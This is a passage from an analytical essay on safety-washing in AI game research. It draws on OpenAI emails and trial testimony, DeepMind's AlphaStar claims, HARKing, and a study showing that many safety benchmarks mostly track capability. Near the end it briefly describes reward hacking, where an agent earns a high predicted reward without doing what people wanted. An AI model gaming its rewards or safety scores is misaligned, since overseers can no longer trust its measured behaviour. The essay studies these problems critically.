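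In January 2016, a correspondent warned Musk that giving away AI research might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AGI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI had publicly presented openness as a way to spread the benefits of AI, but the email shows that recruitment was also a reason, one the founders did not advertise. By the time of the Dota project, competition had become a reason for secrecy. Brockman testified that DeepMind was attempting something similar with another game and had "nothing" yet, which contributed to OpenAI's decision not to release its code.

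The mission also mattered to donors. Musk testified that he gave his $38 million solely because OpenAI had committed to remaining a nonprofit. His lawsuit depended on this claim, so it needs independent support, and an email from September 2017 provides a little. In it, Zilis told Musk that Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had been annoyed by the plan for a for-profit. According to Altman, Karnofsky might give a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Karnofsky had made no firm commitment, and the condition concerned OpenAI's legal structure.

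Brockman made the clearest statement about the mission's usefulness in a January 2018 email to Musk: "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground." To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit and put more effort into the problem of controlling AI, "rather than the fig leaf you've noted in other institutions". OpenAI's founders were accusing other laboratories of safety-washing four years before Scholl proposed the term.

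A critic could read "tool" as an admission that safety was a means of winning support. But Brockman also wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI should not take part in a reckless race. He may have believed this sincerely and also known that it made him look good. He had reason to emphasise safety whatever he believed, because he was writing to a donor who cared about AI risk and was threatening to leave.

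He cited Dota as evidence that OpenAI's approach to AGI would work and, separately, cited safety as a reason to trust OpenAI with AGI. But he did not tell Musk that the Dota bot made AI safer, even though Musk was probably the donor most likely to reward such a claim.

Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI's safety researchers could complicate its fundraising. In January 2018, OpenAI was considering raising money by selling a new cryptocurrency, known as an initial coin offering. Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about the idea and that their support was really important. OpenAI dropped the idea soon afterwards, but Musk had also refused to support it, so it isn't clear how much the safety team's objections mattered.

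### DeepMind and Google

DeepMind's early history follows a similar order. In December 2013, it reported that a single learning method could play seven Atari games. Google bought the company the next month for $400 million or more, according to press reports. The Atari work was DeepMind's best-known result at the time and very likely increased the company's value, though Google was also buying a team of researchers that other companies wanted.

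According to press reports at the time, Google agreed as a condition of the sale to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. If so, the founders were using their bargaining power to obtain a safeguard, rather than using safety to obtain money. The board may have been weak, since Google never published a list of its members, but that would not show that Google paid more because DeepMind had talked about safety.

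The sale gave DeepMind access to far more computing power. In his July 2017 email, Sutskever estimated that DeepMind had rented 5,000 GPUs from Google Brain, another of Google's AI teams, to develop AlphaGo. He wanted the same number for all of OpenAI. Sutskever was a competitor and used the estimate to argue for a bigger budget, but it suggests how much computing power a game project could use with a rich company's funding.

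DeepMind's progress also made OpenAI more willing to spend money. In February 2016, Brockman asked Musk whether to improve the salaries OpenAI was offering. Musk told him to raise them, adding that DeepMind was "causing me extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". Less than a month earlier, DeepMind had announced that AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player. Musk mentioned DeepMind's "major progress" without naming Go, so the connection with AlphaGo is only a plausible guess. Still, the email is good evidence that fear of a rival's AI led directly to spending. Musk was afraid of who would control the technology, and his support did not depend on anyone arguing that a game result was good for safety.

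### Safety claims about particular games

Neither the published OpenAI emails nor the published reports of the trial testimony show anyone funding or approving work because of a safety claim about a game. OpenAI made no safety claim in its posts on self-play and hide-and-seek, so those posts could not have won support in this way.

The absence of evidence means more for OpenAI than for most companies, because Musk's lawyers had access to its internal documents and were trying to prove that its leaders had used a noble purpose to get his money. An email proposing to present Dota as safety research would have helped them. But they were mainly looking for promises about the nonprofit, and might have overlooked a message about how to describe the Dota bot.

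The absence of such evidence means little for DeepMind, because no lawsuit has exposed its correspondence in the same way. When DeepMind wrote in 2019 that AlphaStar's techniques would help with safety, Google had owned the company for five years. The sentence may have pleased Google's managers or impressed potential recruits, but nobody has published a document that shows this. In the 2026 call for research on multi-agent safety, Google DeepMind and its partners were giving money to outside researchers rather than seeking it.

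### The argument for working at the frontier

OpenAI's best answer to its critics is that it was open about its capability work and gave a safety reason for it. In his first email to Musk about the project, in May 2015, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI wrote in its April 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AGI affected society, and that advocating safety and good policy would not be enough.

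According to the argument, somebody will build AGI, and the outcome depends partly on who does it and how careful they are. A laboratory that falls behind will have little influence over the leaders, and its researchers may be unable to study the most dangerous systems. People who care about safety should therefore build the most capable systems themselves. On this view, work on Dota served safety by keeping OpenAI among the leaders, even if nothing about the bot itself was safe.

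Sutskever's email of July 2017 follows this reasoning closely. He listed four things OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI": the best AI results each year, more GPUs, more staff and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. None is a safety measure, and a critic would say that the word "safe" added nothing. Sutskever could reply that the list covered what OpenAI lacked, and that its views on safety would not matter without those things.

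The argument is a good defence against the charge of deception, because anyone who read the charter knew that OpenAI intended to advance capabilities. It is less convincing as a justification for a particular project, because almost any impressive result helps a laboratory stay at the frontier. The argument would support Dota, chess or a better advertising system about equally well. It also gives every laboratory that distrusts its competitors a reason to speed up, which makes the race more dangerous for all of them.

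Some OpenAI staff made this last objection in February 2018, when Musk told them he was leaving to develop AGI at Tesla. Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, testified that Musk wanted to build it very fast because he was afraid of what someone else would do with it. Achiam told him this was unsafe, and Musk called him a "jackass". Colleagues later gave Achiam a golden donkey trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety".

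Brockman testified that Musk told the same meeting that he would not work on safety, because catching up was more important. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk presented himself at the trial as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. Both witnesses against him had large holdings in OpenAI, and Achiam's were worth more than $50 million. If their accounts are accurate, Musk took the argument for working at the frontier so far that it left no room for safety research.

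The frontier argument may also explain why OpenAI made no safety claims for its games. A laboratory that has publicly said it must build the most capable AI to make AI safe can present a stronger Dota bot without adding a separate safety claim. DeepMind did not make that argument when it announced AlphaStar, and claimed instead that the training methods themselves would be useful for safety.

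## Is this safety-washing or ordinary scientific practice?

Machine-learning researchers often make loose claims about the social value of technical work, so a weak safety claim about game research may only reflect the habits of the field. It may still mislead people, and readers cannot easily check it because many safety tests mostly measure general ability.

### What influential papers give as their reasons

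Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence. They recorded which qualities the authors presented as desirable and how the authors justified their choice of project.

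| How the paper treats the needs of society | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Does not mention any | 68% |
| Mentions one without explaining the connection | 17% |
| Explains the connection to some extent | 11% |
| Explains it rigorously | 4% |

Authors valued performance in 96% of the papers and novelty in 77%. Only two papers mentioned that the work might do harm, and only one of those discussed that possibility. Authors who mentioned a practical use usually did so in the introduction and seldom returned to it.

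Game research fits this pattern. DeepMind's researchers chose StarCraft because it was hard, and their AlphaStar paper ended with a few possible but untested uses. In 2019, it was normal for a paper to leave out safety and to offer little support for claims about benefits. But DeepMind made its safety claim on its blog, where peer reviewers could not challenge it as they could have in a paper.

Birhane and colleagues chose famous papers because these show what the field rewards. Their percentages may therefore not hold for ordinary papers, and they do not measure whether researchers adjust their stated reasons to please funders. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, a 2025 study that used a computer to classify such values, proposes checking whether they correlate with funding sources, which would directly test one part of the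 critics' suspicion.

### What authors wrote when a conference asked

In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, both good and bad. The rule was new, so most researchers probably wrote down their reasons and worries only when the research was finished or nearly finished.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed all 1,898 accepted papers. Statements averaged 169 words, and about 10% of authors in effect declined to write one. Authors used words meaning "positive" an average of 4.6 times per statement and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times. This crude measure suggests that they preferred to discuss benefits. Ashurst and colleagues think some authors may have confused the statement with a similar part of grant applications, where researchers are supposed to advertise the good their work will do.

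"Safety" appeared 202 times in these statements, while "robust" and "robustness" together appeared 569 times. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of them and found that 64 discussed robustness or reliability. Authors mostly treated robustness as a technical merit, but some added that it matters where safety is at stake, as in self-driving cars. DeepMind had made the same connection in its announcements about AlphaStar. The connection was evidently common, even among researchers with no famous result to promote.

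Many authors did not take broader impact statements seriously. For *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 researchers, about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper. Most of those had spent less than two hours on the statement, and more than 75% believed that it did not affect whether the conference accepted their paper. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one respondent wrote. Others said they valued being made to think about the effects of their work. The survey was small and anyone could answer it, but most statements were short, which is consistent with its findings.

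*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) presented ReBeL, a poker program from Facebook that beat a top professional over 7,500 hands. Their impact statement listed auctions, negotiations, cybersecurity and self-driving vehicles as possible uses. That was optimistic, because their proof that ReBeL works covers only two-player zero-sum games, and most negotiations can leave both sides better off.

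The ReBeL team was much more precise about the main risk, the system's "potential for cheating in recreational games such as poker". Earlier poker programs generally assumed particular bet sizes and chip counts, and retraining them for others took too long to be useful during a game. ReBeL could adapt in seconds. Partly for this reason, the team kept its poker code private and instead released a version for Liar's Dice, which people play less competitively.

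The ReBeL statement shows that game researchers did not automatically claim a safety benefit when a conference asked how their work might affect society. The paper does use the word "safe", but in a sense from game theory that is unrelated to AI safety. "Safe search" looks ahead in a way that keeps the program, on average, playing an equilibrium strategy, so that an opponent cannot exploit it.

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021. Authors instead filled in a checklist, which asked among other things whether they had discussed possible harms.

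### How a late reason differs from a late hypothesis

Psychologists have long debated a related practice, which Kerr (1998) named HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". A researcher who does this presents a hypothesis suggested by the results as if they had made it in advance. Kerr cited surveys suggesting that some forms of HARKing were common and that researchers widely disapproved of them.

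Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, gives the example of a researcher who has some students eat an apple every day for a week, has others eat none, and measures many outcomes. Suppose there are 20 unrelated outcomes and apples affect none of them. The chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test of significance is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If that outcome happens to be mood, and the researcher writes that theory had predicted an effect on mood, readers will mistake a chance result for a successful prediction. The 2023 paper *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* explains that this was Kerr's real concern, because an effect that doesn't exist can become the basis of a theory.

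A laboratory misleads readers in a similar way if it says it took up a game for safety reasons but thought of safety only afterwards. Readers will assume that the researchers designed the experiments with safety in mind and that the results could have counted against the safety claim. They will also learn less about the real reasons for the work.

Rubin argues, however, that a hypothesis can deserve belief no matter when somebody thought of it. If earlier studies show that vitamin C improves mood and that apples contain it, readers can judge from those studies how likely apples are to improve mood. They can then treat a new experiment on apples as separate evidence, even if its result prompted the researcher to look up the earlier studies. Kerr doubted that people who know a result can fairly estimate what they would have believed without it. Rubin replies that scientists have to give their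 reasons publicly, where others can check them.

The same reasoning shows where the comparison with safety claims fails. Let H be the claim that a training method makes AI systems outside the game safer, and let E be the result that the trained agent beats professional players. By Bayes' rule,

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The last fraction is the probability of the victory if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A method can produce a strong player whether or not it makes anything else safer, so the fraction is close to 1 and the victory barely changes the odds that the claim is true, even if the laboratory made the claim before the match. An apple experiment tests a prediction about apples, however late the researcher made it, but a game result does not usually test the safety claim. Making the claim early would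 show that the laboratory was sincere, but testing it would still require a different experiment.

Researchers can also be open about having formed a hypothesis late. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?*, a 2020 article, distinguishes secret late hypotheses from openly declared ones, a distinction it credits to Hollenbeck and Wright. When DeepMind wrote in January 2019 that AlphaStar's methods "may prove useful" for safety, it was describing a possible future use, not claiming that safety was the original purpose, so Kerr's definition does not fit. The definition fits better when somebody later misstates why the work was done, as the Hexus article did by making safety the motive for the whole project.

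Machine learning has its own forms of the practice. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, a 2021 paper, gives the example of testing various ideas on a benchmark and publishing only the most promising. Researchers may also choose the measure or the data after seeing the results. *HARK Side of Deep Learning*, from 2019, argues that such behaviour recurs in the field and that intense competition may encourage it. A company that ran a new model on ten safety tests and advertised only the three where the model had improved would be doing much the same.

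### Scholl's account of safety-washing

In his 2022 essay on safety-washing, Adam Scholl judges a claim by whether it misleads people, regardless of when it was made. One of his examples is the oil company Chevron, which owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. According to a book he cites, Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on advertisements about it. He warns that the book is hostile to Chevron and that this claim may be misleading.

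A milder example is the hotel sign asking guests to reuse their towels. Scholl guesses that these signs do a little good and that some of the people who put them up really care, but suspects that hotels would worry less about wasted water if water cost them less. So a claim can be partly true, and even sincere, and still be prominent because it serves somebody's interests.

Researchers at a game laboratory might also honestly believe that their training method will help with safety, and it might help slightly. They would still be safety-washing, in Scholl's sense, if they led people to expect much more. To apply this standard, a critic has to estimate how much the work contributes to safety, and the essay offers no way to measure that.

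### A statistical test for safety benchmarks

Ren and colleagues provided a measure for one kind of evidence, the benchmarks on which developers compare language models. They wanted to know whether a model scores well on a safety benchmark because it is safer or just because it is more capable. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on ordinary capability benchmarks. The researchers used 12, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and 26 chat models.
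2. Put the scores in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. Find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. Statisticians call this the first principal component, PC₁. It accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models.
4. Use those weights to give each model i a single capability score, (B · PC₁)ᵢ.
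5. Rank the models by capability and by their scores on a safety benchmark, arranged so that higher means safer, and see how well the two rankings agree.

For the last step they used Spearman's correlation. If there are m models and no ties, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [m(m² − 1)]

Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 for capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 for safety. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or 80%. The correlation ranges from −100% for opposite rankings to 100% for identical ones.

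For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
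| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people have used to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons | −87.5% |

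About half the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A company could improve its score on these by training a larger model, then present the improvement as progress on safety.

Ren and colleagues give the example of Google DeepMind, which reported results on part of BBQ, a test of social bias, as a measure of safety. BBQ has one set of questions whose context leaves the answer unclear and another whose context settles it. The reported results were from the second set, which was meant for comparison and mostly tests reading comprehension. Scores on that set had a 76.8% correlation with capability, compared with −37.3% for the first set.

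MACHIAVELLI is the benchmark most relevant to games. A language model plays text adventures by choosing a character's actions, and the benchmark records how well the model plays, how much harm it does and how far it seeks power. The negative correlation means that more capable models tended to behave somewhat worse. A company could not expect to improve its safety score just by building a more capable model, so a game can measure an aspect of safety that does not come with ordinary progress in capability.

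The models' scores on MACHIAVELLI differed little, and ranking them can make small differences look important. With only 26 models, a measured correlation of −50% is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −14% to −75%. The real uncertainty is probably larger because many of the models came from the same few families.

### Criticism and later work

A high correlation with general capabilities does not prove that a benchmark is useless for safety. A model that knows more facts repeats fewer falsehoods, which may protect people. Ren and colleagues argue that developers will make models more knowledgeable anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that remain or grow as models improve. Someone still has to check that the expected improvement happens.

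A low correlation with capability also doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, as the researchers acknowledge, since a test that measured nothing would have one too. The biological weapons test is a special case. It asks about dangerous knowledge, and the researchers reversed the score so that knowing less counts as safer. The score therefore has a strong negative correlation with capability. This makes the test hard to misuse for publicity, although the correlation reveals little about how a model behaves.

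Whether a benchmark is misleading can also depend on how researchers use it. The Brier score, a measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models. This makes it a poor way to compare different models, but researchers can still use it to compare two methods of improving one model. Ren and colleagues accept this, but they do not expect researchers to keep to such limits once a benchmark becomes popular.

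*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a January 2026 paper, argues that safety tests differ from capability tests because they require a judgement about harm. By that standard, GPT-5 may be less safe than the much weaker GPT-2, which cannot help anyone design a weapon. The paper adds that safety depends on how people use a system and in what setting. A correlation between two sets of model scores does not account for harm, use or setting.

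*Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026) extends the work of Ren and colleagues to agents, which take actions as well as answering questions. It compares how often models refuse to complete harmful tasks with how well they recognise harmless behaviour. The correlation was near zero across all the models tested but unstable in small groups of them, which is a reason not to rely on any single correlation from a few dozen systems. The paper also cites a review of 210 safety benchmarks, which found recurring gaps between the behaviour that benchmarks measure and the risks that researchers discuss.

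Safety benchmarks also often disagree with one another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026) examined 56 benchmarks and compared those with the same label. Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models similarly. Benchmarks for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often did not, and some pairs were negatively correlated. The study does not conclude that the tests are badly made, because a word like "bias" may cover several different things. But a company's good result on one refusal test is little evidence of how it would do on another.

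None of these methods can determine why a laboratory began a project. The test by Ren and colleagues needs scores for many systems on a shared safety measure, but AlphaStar had ratings and win rates in a single game. Researchers could adapt the idea by building the same system with and without league training, then checking whether a measure of safety improved more than general ability did. This would test DeepMind's claim but wouldn't show when anyone there first thought of it.

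### Games chosen for safety research

Some researchers used games because they had a safety problem to study. DeepMind, for example, named its 2017 grid games for their purpose, calling them AI Safety Gridworlds.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used ordinary Atari games. They wanted people to be able to teach an agent a goal too complicated to write down as a formula. The agent could not see the game's score. Instead, it learned what to aim for from people, who watched pairs of short clips of its behaviour and chose the one they preferred in each pair.

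The agent learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots although people judged less than 1% of its behaviour. It could also learn new behaviours from about an hour of human time. The abstract presents this as a way to reduce the effort of human oversight but never uses the word "safety", so a search for that word would miss one of the clearest cases of a safety motive. The design of the experiment is better evidence, because the researchers hid the score from the agent and would have had no reason to do so if they only wanted a high score.

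A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, let people both show the agent how to play and judge its behaviour. A neural network learned to predict what people would reward, and the agent trained on those predictions. In seven of nine games, the agent did better than a program that only imitated people, and in two it did better than people can.

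Ibarz and colleagues also studied reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high predicted reward without doing what people wanted, and measured the effect of mistakes in people's judgements. DeepMind's StarCraft team had discussed similar failures in 2017, but only as a sign that the game was hard.

Work that starts with a safety motive may not stay separate from capability research. Developers later used learning from human preferences to turn language models into helpful assistants, and MT-Bench, which measures how much people would prefer a model's answers, has a 78.7% correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues conclude that companies can easily misuse such measures as evidence of safety. The Atari research is among the best cases of safety work with games when judged by timing, but its results are more mixed in substance because the method made AI both easier to direct and more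 commercially useful.

### Does a late safety reason do harm?

Researchers often cannot know in advance what their work will be good for. Five years after its invention, a method for generating difficult mazes turned out to help agents learn the right goal. If scientists couldn't mention uses they hadn't planned, others would be slower to learn of them. One of the harms of HARKing that Kerr lists is that it makes scientists less open to lucky discoveries, and a ban on giving reasons after the fact could do the same.

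An announcement also has a different audience from a paper. Most people have no use for exploitability figures and want to know why anybody would spend years on a video game. A sentence about possible benefits is a fair answer as long as they are presented as uncertain. Thinking about consequences late can still be worthwhile, as when the ReBeL team kept its poker code private.

These are good arguments for letting researchers report new uses, but they do not justify a laboratory promising a benefit that is only possible or describing a new use as its original aim. Researchers can easily write "we later noticed that this might help with safety", and readers then know what to look for in the experiments.

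Adding safety motives after the fact can do harm by misdirecting money and careers. Ren and colleagues point out that popular benchmarks influence where funding and effort go, and popular stories about what counts as safety research probably do too. If a funder pays for a stronger game-playing system in the belief that it is paying for safety, it has less money left for research on oversight or deception. Similarly, someone who wants to reduce the risks of AI may spend years on capability research because a company's leaders speak well about safety.

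The worry about funding is reasonable for game research, but there is no proven case. The argument is more convincing for language models, because their safety scores influence purchases and regulation, and companies have published misleading scores.

Adding safety motives after the fact also makes real safety work harder to recognise. Suppose 20 of 100 research projects are mainly about safety, and the researchers on all 20 describe them that way. If no other researchers do, the description is completely reliable. If researchers on a quarter of the other 80 projects also use it, only half the projects described as mainly about safety really are. This can happen without anyone lying, since those researchers may have noticed a real but slight connection to safety.

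Rivals can usually expose an exaggerated capability claim by running the system on a standard test. Safety researchers have fewer reliable tests, as the disagreement among benchmarks shows, so exaggerated safety claims may last longer. This seems a more serious danger than the occasional misdirected grant. It also gives laboratories a reason to be stricter about safety claims than about other promised benefits, even though loose claims are normal in the field.

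Dan Hendrycks, who worked on the study by Ren and colleagues, helped introduce the X-Risk Sheet, a form for papers that claim to reduce existential risk. Researchers must use it to explain how their work would reduce that risk and to give evidence that the work does more than advance capabilities. A critic objected that researchers would fill in the form carelessly just before a deadline, and that it would push even more of them to talk about safety when they had nothing to say about it. The NeurIPS statements of 2020 suggest that this happens when a conference asks everyone for a statement.

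One of Hendrycks's colleagues replied that vague claims are easier to abuse than written ones, because critics can challenge a specific argument. The colleague suggested requiring the form only from people who claim to do safety research or want funding for it, which would avoid much of the problem that NeurIPS had. To complete such a form for AlphaStar, DeepMind would have needed evidence that league training made some system outside StarCraft safer, and it had published none.
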